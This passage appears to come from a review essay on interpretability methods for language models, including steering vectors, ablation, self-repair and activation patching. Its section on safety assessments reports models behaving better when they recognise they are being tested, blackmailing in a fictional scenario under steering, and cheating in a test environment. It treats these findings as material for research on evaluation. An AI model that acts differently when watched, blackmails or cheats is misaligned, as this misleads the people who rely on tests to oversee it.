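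The three-number example shows one way this can happen. The second number is 1 for both polite prompts and 0 for both rude ones, so the direction (0, 1, 0) separates them perfectly. Multiplying each activation by v, number by number, and adding the products gives the polite prompts scores of 19 and 7 and the rude ones 9 and −3, so one rude prompt ranks above a polite one. The direction (0, 1, 0) is therefore the better detector, but adding it does not change the tone, because the later layers do not use the second number to set it. It is like Woodward's barometer, which predicts the storm without causing it. Wu and colleagues did not show that their probes failed for this reason, but the example shows that good detection does not imply control.

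Directions that control a model's behaviour may not detect concepts well either. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested, as detectors, directions that a model had learned through further training on a task. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, these directions changed behaviour effectively but detected the relevant concepts only 69 to 71 percent of the time, averaged over layers. Random directions did so about 66 percent of the time, and directions from a good probe 96 percent.

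### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Steering vectors work well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested them on Llama 2, an older Meta model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked on average for many of the behaviours, but earlier research on the same material had found that steering often had no effect on individual questions or pushed the answer the wrong way. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples with and without the behaviour pointed in roughly the same direction, and when the two groups of examples overlapped less along the vector.

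In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor of steering success was

ratio = (length of v)² / (variance within the first set + variance within the second set).

In the politeness example, v has a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10. The variances of the three numbers add up to 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 in each set, or 10 in total, so the ratio is 10/10 = 1. Across the real models and datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how much the model's answers shifted as steering got stronger, so it accounted for about 58 percent of the variation in that shift. Controlling for differences between datasets or between layers hardly changed the correlation.

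To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known direction plus noise. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely the recovered vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). In the politeness example, the true direction is (1, 0, 0), and its cosine with v is 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The artificial data contained a direction for the behaviour by design, but researchers are still trying to find out whether a real model has one. The results therefore do not establish that steering works on a real model when the vector has found such a direction. Braun suspects that the behaviours that steer badly do not lie along a straight line. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their evidence is a correlation, so something else could cause both the clean separation and the successful steering. They also measured changes in multiple-choice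 answers, which show little about whether the model can still write well.

Braun also reports that seven ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well. This makes it harder to believe that there is a single "true" vector.

### Is the vector unique?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector can never be unique. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output scores is roughly

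new scores ≈ old scores + αJv,

where J is a table of slopes showing how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. Suppose there is some other vector, v₀, that the later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

and adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v. The directions that J ignores make up its null space. In the politeness example, (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (3, −50, 7) would all affect the tone equally, and there are infinitely many others.

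The algebra is correct, but its relevance depends on how much of a real model's activation has no effect on the output. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, usually many more than there are numbers in the activation, so it need not have a null space. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by running 200 prompts through two models and counting the directions in which the activations varied appreciably. They found between 57 and 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. They reported that about 94 percent of directions were unused in the Llama model and 87 percent in the Qwen model, but their counts imply over 98 percent and 93 percent.

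These counts show the number of directions in which activations vary. They do not measure the null space of J, which consists of the directions the later layers do not respond to. The later layers may still respond to a direction in which activations do not vary. And if each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions of variation, whatever the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two kinds of unused direction coincide.

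In their main experiment, they made vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and altered each by adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. They then used automatic classifiers to compare the replies produced with the original and altered vectors. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

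But the altered vector is hardly an alternative to v, since it still contains all of v. A serious alternative would contain none of v and still produce the same behaviour. If a tablet of aspirin and chalk relieved headaches as well as aspirin alone, we would still credit the aspirin. The change may also have been tiny. If v has a length of 10, adding a vector of length 1 turns it by less than six degrees.

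The comparison also leaves out the unsteered model. If v had barely changed the formality of the replies, the altered vector would barely have changed it either, and the two would have matched only because neither had much effect. This may explain one of the stranger results, for sentiment in Llama. A vector made by a different method had a cosine of −0.54 with the original, so it pointed partly in the opposite direction, yet the replies differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The two vectors may work equally well, or neither may do much.

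Venkatesh and Kurapath do compare steered and unsteered models in an appendix, using the scores for the next token. In this test the added vector was as long as v itself. The figures are distances between lists of scores:

| Model and trait | From unsteered to steered with v | From v to v plus the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
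| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 |

Across all five traits, the added vectors moved Qwen's scores 85 to 105 percent as far as the original steering had, and Llama's 54 to 84 percent as far. The last column would be close to zero if these vectors had no effect on the models, so the vectors are not in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion because replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the scores more than adding a vector at right angles to v did. The ratio of the smaller change to the larger was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But geometry alone would produce a ratio below 1. If v has length L, adding a vector of that length at right angles moves the activation by L, while replacing v with a random vector moves it by about √2 × L, since two random directions in a space this large are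 nearly at right angles. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within the range they found in Qwen. The lower ratios in Llama are mild evidence that v affects the output more than a random vector of the same length does.

Despite these problems, it remains true that output alone cannot identify a vector exactly if the model ignores any direction at all, and Braun's differently made vectors suggest that this limit is a real problem. How much it matters depends on the claim. A researcher who says that something in the vector makes the model more formal can accept many versions of the vector, but one who says that this vector *is* the model's concept of formality needs a reason to prefer it to the others.

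### Steering with random directions

Random directions are a tougher test, because they contain almost nothing of v. Hsu and colleagues used them in experiments with a new method of steering. Ordinary steering adds the same amount of a direction d to every activation. Their method lets the amount depend on the activation:

h → h + (c·h + b)d.

Here c is a list of numbers as long as the activation h, and c·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The researchers took d from a probe, then trained c and the constant b on ten examples of the desired behaviour, separately at each layer. They tested the method on 11 tasks, including arithmetic with written steps, translation and changing to a more positive tone. They did not tell the model in the prompt what to do.

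As a control, they replaced d with a random direction, or with a single neuron at each layer. These are the average success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Direction | Same strength everywhere | Strength depends on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| From a probe | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Random | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Single neuron | 29.0% | 64.0% |

At a fixed steering strength, the probe's direction did about twice as well as a random one, which is good evidence that the direction matters. But when the random direction's strength could vary, it did better than the probe's direction at fixed strength. Random directions and single neurons were competitive with the probe's directions on six of the 11 tasks, including arithmetic, translation and writing C++.

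A random direction has no meaning, so the success must come from something else, most likely c. In Qwen2.5-7B, c and b amount to about 100,000 trained numbers across all the layers. They can detect when the model needs an intervention, and the layers above, which cannot learn anything new, will respond to almost any intervention that comes at the right moment. The model can already do arithmetic and write C++, so it may need only a signal to start. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps raised the same difficulty, because the maps themselves could perform the computation that researchers wanted to attribute to the network.

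The probe's directions still had advantages. They scored 12 to 22 percentage points higher than random directions of the usual kind, depending on the model, and did less damage to other abilities when the researchers steered towards step-by-step arithmetic. They were also far better detectors on average. However, when the researchers used only the best layer for each task, random directions detected concepts 92 percent of the time in Qwen, compared with 99 percent for the probe's. Picking the best of many layers inflates a random direction's score, but the result also suggests that some of the concepts were easy to detect. Finding one good detector after trying many layers is therefore weak evidence that the detector is special.

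### States that no prompt can produce

A vector may be the right one and still push the model into an off-distribution state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could produce the same activation as steering does. They proved that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, the answer is almost surely no. The argument goes roughly like this:

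1. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible prompts form a list. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one activation. The reachable activations are therefore separate points in a continuous space.
2. Take any two prompts, steer the model on one of them, and let g be the squared distance between the steered activation and the ordinary activation on the other. A match means that g = 0.
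3. As the model's parameters vary, g changes very smoothly (mathematicians call it real-analytic). A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero so rarely that randomly chosen parameters have no chance of hitting such a point.
4. For each type of pair, one can construct parameters for which g is greater than zero. So g is not zero everywhere, and a model with random starting parameters has probability zero of producing a match.
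5. Adding up zero probabilities over the whole list of prompts still gives zero. An earlier theorem implies that ordinary training does not create matches.

The proof covers random vectors and differences between averages. Someone could design a vector that turns one prompt's activation into another's, but the two activations would almost surely stop matching at the next token.

The obvious objection is that an exact match is too strict a requirement. If we pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, the probability that it is a fraction is zero, yet there are fractions as close to it as we like. The theorem applies equally to adding a vector too small to change a word of the output and to holding a feature at ten times its maximum. To tell such cases apart, we need to know how far the steered state is from the nearest ordinary one. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

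They did measure some distances, in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their search procedure tries every token in the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, with a remaining distance of practically zero. But it failed at the first token every time with steered activations, because even the closest token's activation was clearly some distance away.

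When they took the closest tokens anyway, these usually spelled out the original prompt. In one example, they asked a small Llama model how to get ahead in a career quickly and added a vector for an "evil" personality. The steered model's response included advice not to hesitate to sabotage people who were in the way. The closest tokens spelled out the same career question, and the unsteered model's response to it was advice about clear goals and building a network.

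When researchers add a vector at one layer, the distance between the steered and original activations at that layer is simply the length of the added vector. The measured distance therefore mostly reflects how strongly they chose to steer. To know whether it is large, we would have to compare it with the distance between ordinary activations, for example those before and after someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

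Mishra and colleagues also found that filling the prompt with examples could stop a model refusing requests, as steering can, but moved its activations further from the steered ones. The two methods may well work differently inside the model, but the total distance is a poor test of this because dozens of added examples change activations for many reasons unrelated to refusal. A better test would be whether the examples moved the activations along the steering vector.

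In the same experiments, doubling the strength of the "evil" vector made two of the three models produce garbage. Fluent, on-topic text gives some reassurance that steering has not put a model into an unusual internal state, though such a state can also produce fluent text. Craver and colleagues require an artificial change to match the natural one in kind and size. This is a better standard than an exact match, but few steering experiments report enough to show whether they meet it.

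### Steering in safety assessments

AI companies test new models in invented situations to see whether the models will deceive or harm people. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its automated audits, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

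Steering might let researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see how it would otherwise behave. Anthropic tried this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers steered against features related to evaluations, and also used vectors made by contrasting statements that a scenario was real with statements that it was fictional. The model's outputs then mentioned less often that it was being tested. Mishra and colleagues report that the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that unsafe behaviour increased under steering, reaching 8 percent in one trial with a particular vector.

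One explanation is that the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But the intervention might also have been "fat-handed" and weakened the model's good behaviour directly, whether or not the model thought it was being tested. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how irrelevant vectors of similar strength affect the model's behaviour.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model from China, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary written largely by AI, reports that the team made control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about putting a book on the top shelf and one about putting it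 on the bottom shelf. The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" usually led to blackmail, while under steering towards "top shelf" the model said it was in a test and didn't blackmail anyone.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the size of the effect to measure evaluation awareness. Awareness may still matter, though, because the book vector changed how often the model mentioned being tested as well as how it behaved, so it may have altered awareness by accident. That explanation is harder to square with other results, in which effects did not always grow steadily with the strength of steering. According to Smith, the team still thought Anthropic had probably found a real change in behaviour under test, but wanted more evidence before relying on it.

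A single irrelevant vector is also a weak control, because different irrelevant vectors may have very different effects. Researchers need many of them, all as strong as the vector of interest, to see whether its effect is unusual. Van den Heuvel and colleagues' relocated brain lesions served the same purpose.

Another approach is to start with a model whose behaviour outside the test is known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Adding a steering vector during an evaluation made the model act as if it were in ordinary use. Because the researchers already knew how the model behaved there, the result is good evidence that steering can reveal behaviour that a test would otherwise hide. But they had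 trained the model to have one harmless habit with a clear trigger. In a model that learned to recognise tests by itself, awareness of being tested may be linked to many other things the model has learned.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering several open models towards or away from test awareness significantly changed their safety behaviour, but that the effects differed between models. An assessor therefore cannot apply the correction measured in one model to another.

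Researchers can also change what a model believes about a test by telling it something, which avoids internal states that no prompt can produce. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it often cheated, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and the line might have discouraged cheating in some other way, such as by drawing attention to behaviour. Steering remains attractive because telling a model that it is being tested is much easier than convincing it that it isn't.

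cheema complains that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Steering could help to provide one, but only as a rough estimate unless the assessors also report what a large number of irrelevant vectors did. Even without that, an increase in blackmail under steering is a useful warning. If a vector about bookshelves can bring it out, the model's good behaviour is more fragile than its ordinary test results suggest, whatever the vector did inside it.

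## Ablation and patching experiments on language models

Steering adds something to a model's activations, while ablation removes something. If a model gets worse at a task after losing a part, the part may have contributed specifically to that task. But it may instead have supplied something that almost every task needs, or its loss may have disturbed later layers, much as silencing Nif in songbirds disturbed HVC.

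The replacement researchers use for the missing part affects which of these results they see. Suppose one part of a model outputs 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and a later layer produces "bark" if the number is above 5 and "barks" if it is below.

| Replacement | Number the later layer receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | "barks" for every subject |
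| Average | 5 | No basis for choosing |
| Value from another input | 4 or 6 | The verb fits the other sentence's subject |

If a researcher replaces the part's values with zeros, the model makes mistakes only on plural subjects, so the researcher might conclude that the part handles plurals. Using values from another sentence gives a better answer. The mistakes then depend on that other sentence, which shows that the part records whether the subject is singular or plural.

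Now suppose the part always writes 5, and another part adds 1 for plural subjects and subtracts 1 for singular ones. Zero ablation again produces "barks" for every subject, although the first part's output doesn't depend on the subject. The other two methods replace the 5 with the same value, so they change nothing.

### How removing a part changes the scale

Setting a part's output to zero in a real model can also distort the contributions of the other parts. Every part adds its output to the residual stream, so the final score for a token is close to the sum of the parts' contributions. A part's own contribution is called its direct effect. But before the model converts the stream into scores, it divides the stream by a factor, S, proportional to the length of the stream vector. Removing a part usually shortens this vector, which lowers S and magnifies the remaining contributions.

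Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequence for an attention head in the last layer. If the head's direct effect is D, and S′ is the factor after the ablation, then

new score ≈ (S/S′) × (old score − D).

If the old score is 10 and the direct effect is 0.5, we would expect the score to fall to 9.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, it falls only to 9.69. If S/S′ is 1.06, it rises to 10.07, and the head seems to have been lowering the right answer's score.

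They measured this in Pythia-160M, a small model, on the 2 percent of tokens where one head in the last layer had the largest direct effect. The factor shrank in 91 percent of cases when they used values from other inputs, 99 percent with averages and 100 percent with zeros. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token although the head had been supporting it. They chose both heads as clear examples, and zeros do not always have such a strong effect. The problem is easy to avoid by not using zeros or by holding S at its original value during the ablation.

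### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found a larger discrepancy between direct effects and ablation results. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done. They had expected at least as much damage, since removing a layer might also break later layers that relied on it.

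When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

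The term "self-repair", which researchers now use for both changes, suggests that the model has spare parts. It may not. In this table, a first part contributes 1 to the score of the right answer. In one model a backup is ready to take over, and in the other a later part cancels 70 percent of whatever the first part writes:

| | Score when intact | Score without the first part | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
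| Backup takes over | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Later part cancels 70 percent | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −0.3 |

In both models the direct effect is 1, the score falls by only 0.3, and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Only the first model has any redundancy, since the later part of the second just has nothing left to cancel after the ablation. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to look at what the later part was contributing before the ablation.

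Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to individual heads and to ordinary text, using a million tokens for some of the models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in the later layers of models from several families, but it varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the correct token's score rose when the head was removed.

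They traced it to several sources. The change in S made up for about 30 percent of a typical head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as rough. The cancelling neurons in the MLPs accounted for more. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for a tenth or more of a lost head's direct effect, but which neuron did so varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined.

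Models can compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use, which is puzzling. An earlier suggestion was that they learn to do this from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the model at random, but McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves, but after finding the effect of S, they thought many cases might just be side effects of putting the model into an off-distribution state.

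They also offer an explanation that they call speculative. Perhaps many heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the signal never appears and a later head does the job. In support, they found that some heads contributed less when given their own output as extra input. But some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to have any replacement.

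Self-repair is a manageable problem for researchers who only want to know which parts matter, because it is usually incomplete and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who treats the fall in performance as a measure of how much the removed part contributes. A model can do well without a part that it normally uses, just as a monkey can recover its eye movements after losing the superior colliculus.

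### Lesioned models that take aphasia tests

In 2026 several groups compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damaging a model produced the same patterns, this might be a sign that the model and the brain organise language in similar ways.

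In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the connection strengths in one component of one layer. The models then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which tests comprehension, repetition and longer pieces of writing. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked all 112,426 answers from 2,528 lesions for symptoms of aphasia. It also scored 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a large collection of recorded speech, in the same way.

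| Symptom | Transcripts of people | Answers from models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

(Both columns include some undamaged speakers or models.)

The models showed every symptom tested for, but not in the usual human combinations. Speech specialists had labelled 561 of the texts by hand, 306 from people and 255 from models. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three pairs in the models' texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, while none of the models' texts did. Part of the difference arises because the models always generated the most probable next token, which encourages loops. But this would not explain why their texts so rarely showed word-finding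 difficulty.

Damage to MLPs led to vague or irrelevant answers slightly more often, and damage to attention led to more problems with fluency and word form, but the differences were only a percentage point or two for most symptoms. Problems with meaning and grammar came mainly from lesions in early layers, and lesions in roughly the last 30 percent of the layers had almost no effect. The results were similar when Roll and colleagues replaced connection strengths with their averages instead of zeros.

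In a model with 7 billion parameters, lesions to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the researchers had to damage several layers at once to see a clear effect. Larger models may have more redundancy, which would explain this result, but a single layer is also a smaller share of a larger model. An ablation may also have no visible effect because the test doesn't detect the damage. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models can keep their scores on a popular knowledge test after losing 40 percent of their layers, while their predictions of ordinary text get steadily worse.

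Fridriksson and colleagues themselves reached a more favourable conclusion about the resemblance to aphasia. They took a 13-billion-parameter model that processes both text and images, and added random noise to the connection strengths in one layer at a time. They gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that stroke patients had taken, and sorted its mistakes into the same categories. Then they used a formula, fitted to 214 patients for naming and 184 for sentences, to predict which brain areas would be damaged in a patient who made the same mistakes. They compared this predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose mistakes were most similar to the model's.

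The match was better than with five random patients for 67 percent of the naming conditions and 68 percent of the sentence conditions. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences. The larger problem is that the comparison is very weak evidence about the model. The formula gives the typical lesion for a given pattern of mistakes, and patients who make similar mistakes will tend to have that lesion. The match should therefore beat chance for any plausible pattern of mistakes, even a made-up one. The comparison does not take into account which layer the researchers had damaged. Made-up patterns would be a better control than random patients.

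A third group searched for lesions that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on 11 models, which had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers trained a classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts to recognise types of aphasia, and on 259 garbled outputs from models so that it would not mistake ordinary machine failure for aphasia. The search then went as follows:

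1. Remove each attention head by itself, and rank the heads by how much the answer then resembles the chosen type of aphasia.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the classifier gives the chosen type a probability above 0.5.
3. Put back any heads that turn out not to be needed.

Removing attention heads produced aphasia-like language in 54 of 66 attempts, including 15 of 22 for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. Without 101 of its heads, Llama-2-13B-chat began the story of Cinderella with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me". Experts agreed with 90 percent of the labels a classifier gave to a large set of these answers.

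Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions in the same model and task shared a median of 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion. Across 13 pairs, they shared 517 heads, three times as many as expected by chance, and the overlap was statistically significant in 11 pairs. This is evidence against the two deficits depending on different heads, because then their lesions should overlap only by chance. A good case for localisation would need two Broca-like lesions, found on different tasks, to overlap more than a Broca-like lesion and a Wernicke-like lesion do.

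The lesions also failed to generalize. The damaged models did worse on new prompts, but only 1 of 184 new answers showed the intended type of aphasia. From many possible combinations, the search had selected heads whose removal made one particular answer look like Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Steering with a vector made from patients' transcripts generalized better. By the same classifier, it produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models.

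Undoing a lesion doesn't show much either. Restoring a single head usually took the answer below the threshold, but 80 percent of the resulting answers were garbled and only 13 percent looked like healthy speech. Removing a random direction from the activations also "cured" 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions. If almost any disturbance gets rid of a symptom, its disappearance is poor evidence that the experimenter has found the cause.

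### The dormant pathway

Activation patching avoids some of these difficulties, because the new value comes from a real input. But researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, and the mixture can be a state that no input produces. If a and b are the activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, patching b from a along v gives

patched b = b + (v·a − v·b)v,

where v·a measures how far a reaches along v.

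Suppose two inputs produce the activations a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and the model's output is the second number in the activation. The output is 0 for both inputs. Patching from a into b along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, changes b's component along v to match a's. Since v·a = 1/√2 and v·b = −1/√2, the difference is √2, and the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to b. The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1.

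| What is patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The output changed through a number that was the same for both inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens. The first number differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, while the second affects the output but is dormant, staying at 0 on both inputs. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which changes the output. A researcher who tried only that direction would think it carried the information the model uses.

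Researchers commonly train a direction to have the largest possible effect on the output when patched. This search is likely to find the diagonal, even though nobody would choose it by hand. It also has many disconnected directions to use in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Each of the model's MLPs converts 3,072 internal numbers into an output of 768, so at least three quarters of the independent directions are disconnected.

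Makelov and colleagues looked for real cases in sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives milk to someone, and GPT-2 Small correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

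They trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured success by the reduction in the gap between the two names' scores. A 100 percent reduction closes the gap, and a larger one gives the wrong name the higher score.

| What is patched | Reduction in the gap, MLP | Reduction in the gap, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
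| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP column follows the pattern of the two-number example. The direction has a substantial effect, but most of it disappears without the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP does slightly worse than not patching at all. In the most informative control, the researchers replaced the MLP's connection strengths with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, even though that direction cannot reveal anything the MLP had learned.

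The researchers' example of a faithful direction is the one in the residual stream. Every direction there is connected to some later part of the model, so they counted as disconnected anything that three of the name-copying heads could not use to decide where to attend. Removing the disconnected part of the direction made little difference. The direction was also close to the one that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the names, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to it. This is a much better case for understanding than a successful patch alone, because the researchers could say where the signal comes from and what uses it.

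They found illusory directions for facts as well. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, patching one direction in an MLP could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that the same arithmetic applies to a common method for editing facts by changing a model's connections.

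### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop the method for training these directions, object that a sound explanation can also count as an illusion on this definition. Their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had also used. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it clearly comes from the third number.

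But the sound direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. The direction is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the second vector has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching along (0, 0, 1) raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone raises it only to 1.8, so removing the disconnected part reduces the effect by 80 percent.

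That number depends on whether the test rescales the vector. Makelov and colleagues' code stretches vectors like (0, 0.4, 0.2) back to length 1 before patching. This vector has a squared length of 0.2, so stretching it multiplies the effect by 1/0.2 = 5 and restores it completely, although Wu and colleagues write that stretching would make the loss even larger. But the illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes the test as well. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and both directions reduce to that one when their disconnected parts are removed. Neither version of the test can therefore tell the two directions apart here, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network.

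Wu and colleagues argue, independently of the example, that a trained network's activations vary in many directions and that there is no reason to expect later layers to use all of them. A good description of this variation may therefore include a disconnected part. They would call the results facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions.

They also think the evidence from real models is weak. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2 Small's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with about 85 percent in their own study of a different model and task. They take this to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that closing nearly half the logit gap between the two names is a lot for one part of the model, since several parts normally contribute. The gap averages 3.5 without patching, which makes the right name 33 times as likely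 as the wrong one. Closing 46.7 percent of it leaves the right name between six and seven times as likely, so the answer would rarely change even though the preference for the right name had become much weaker.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different claims. Patching this direction does change the output, and that effect is not an illusion. But the result with random connection strengths is a serious objection to the claim that the model ordinarily uses the direction to keep track of names.

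### When off-distribution states matter

The state (0, 1) in the two-number example never occurs on either input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how common such states are. They are hard to avoid when a patch combines parts of different activations. If a model's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that for every convex shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes, some patch of this kind gives a state outside the shape.

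They then tested three common methods on language models: adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation, and patching trained directions. All three produced sets of activations that were further from ordinary sets than comparable ordinary sets were from each other. This shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't show what fraction of individual patches are affected.

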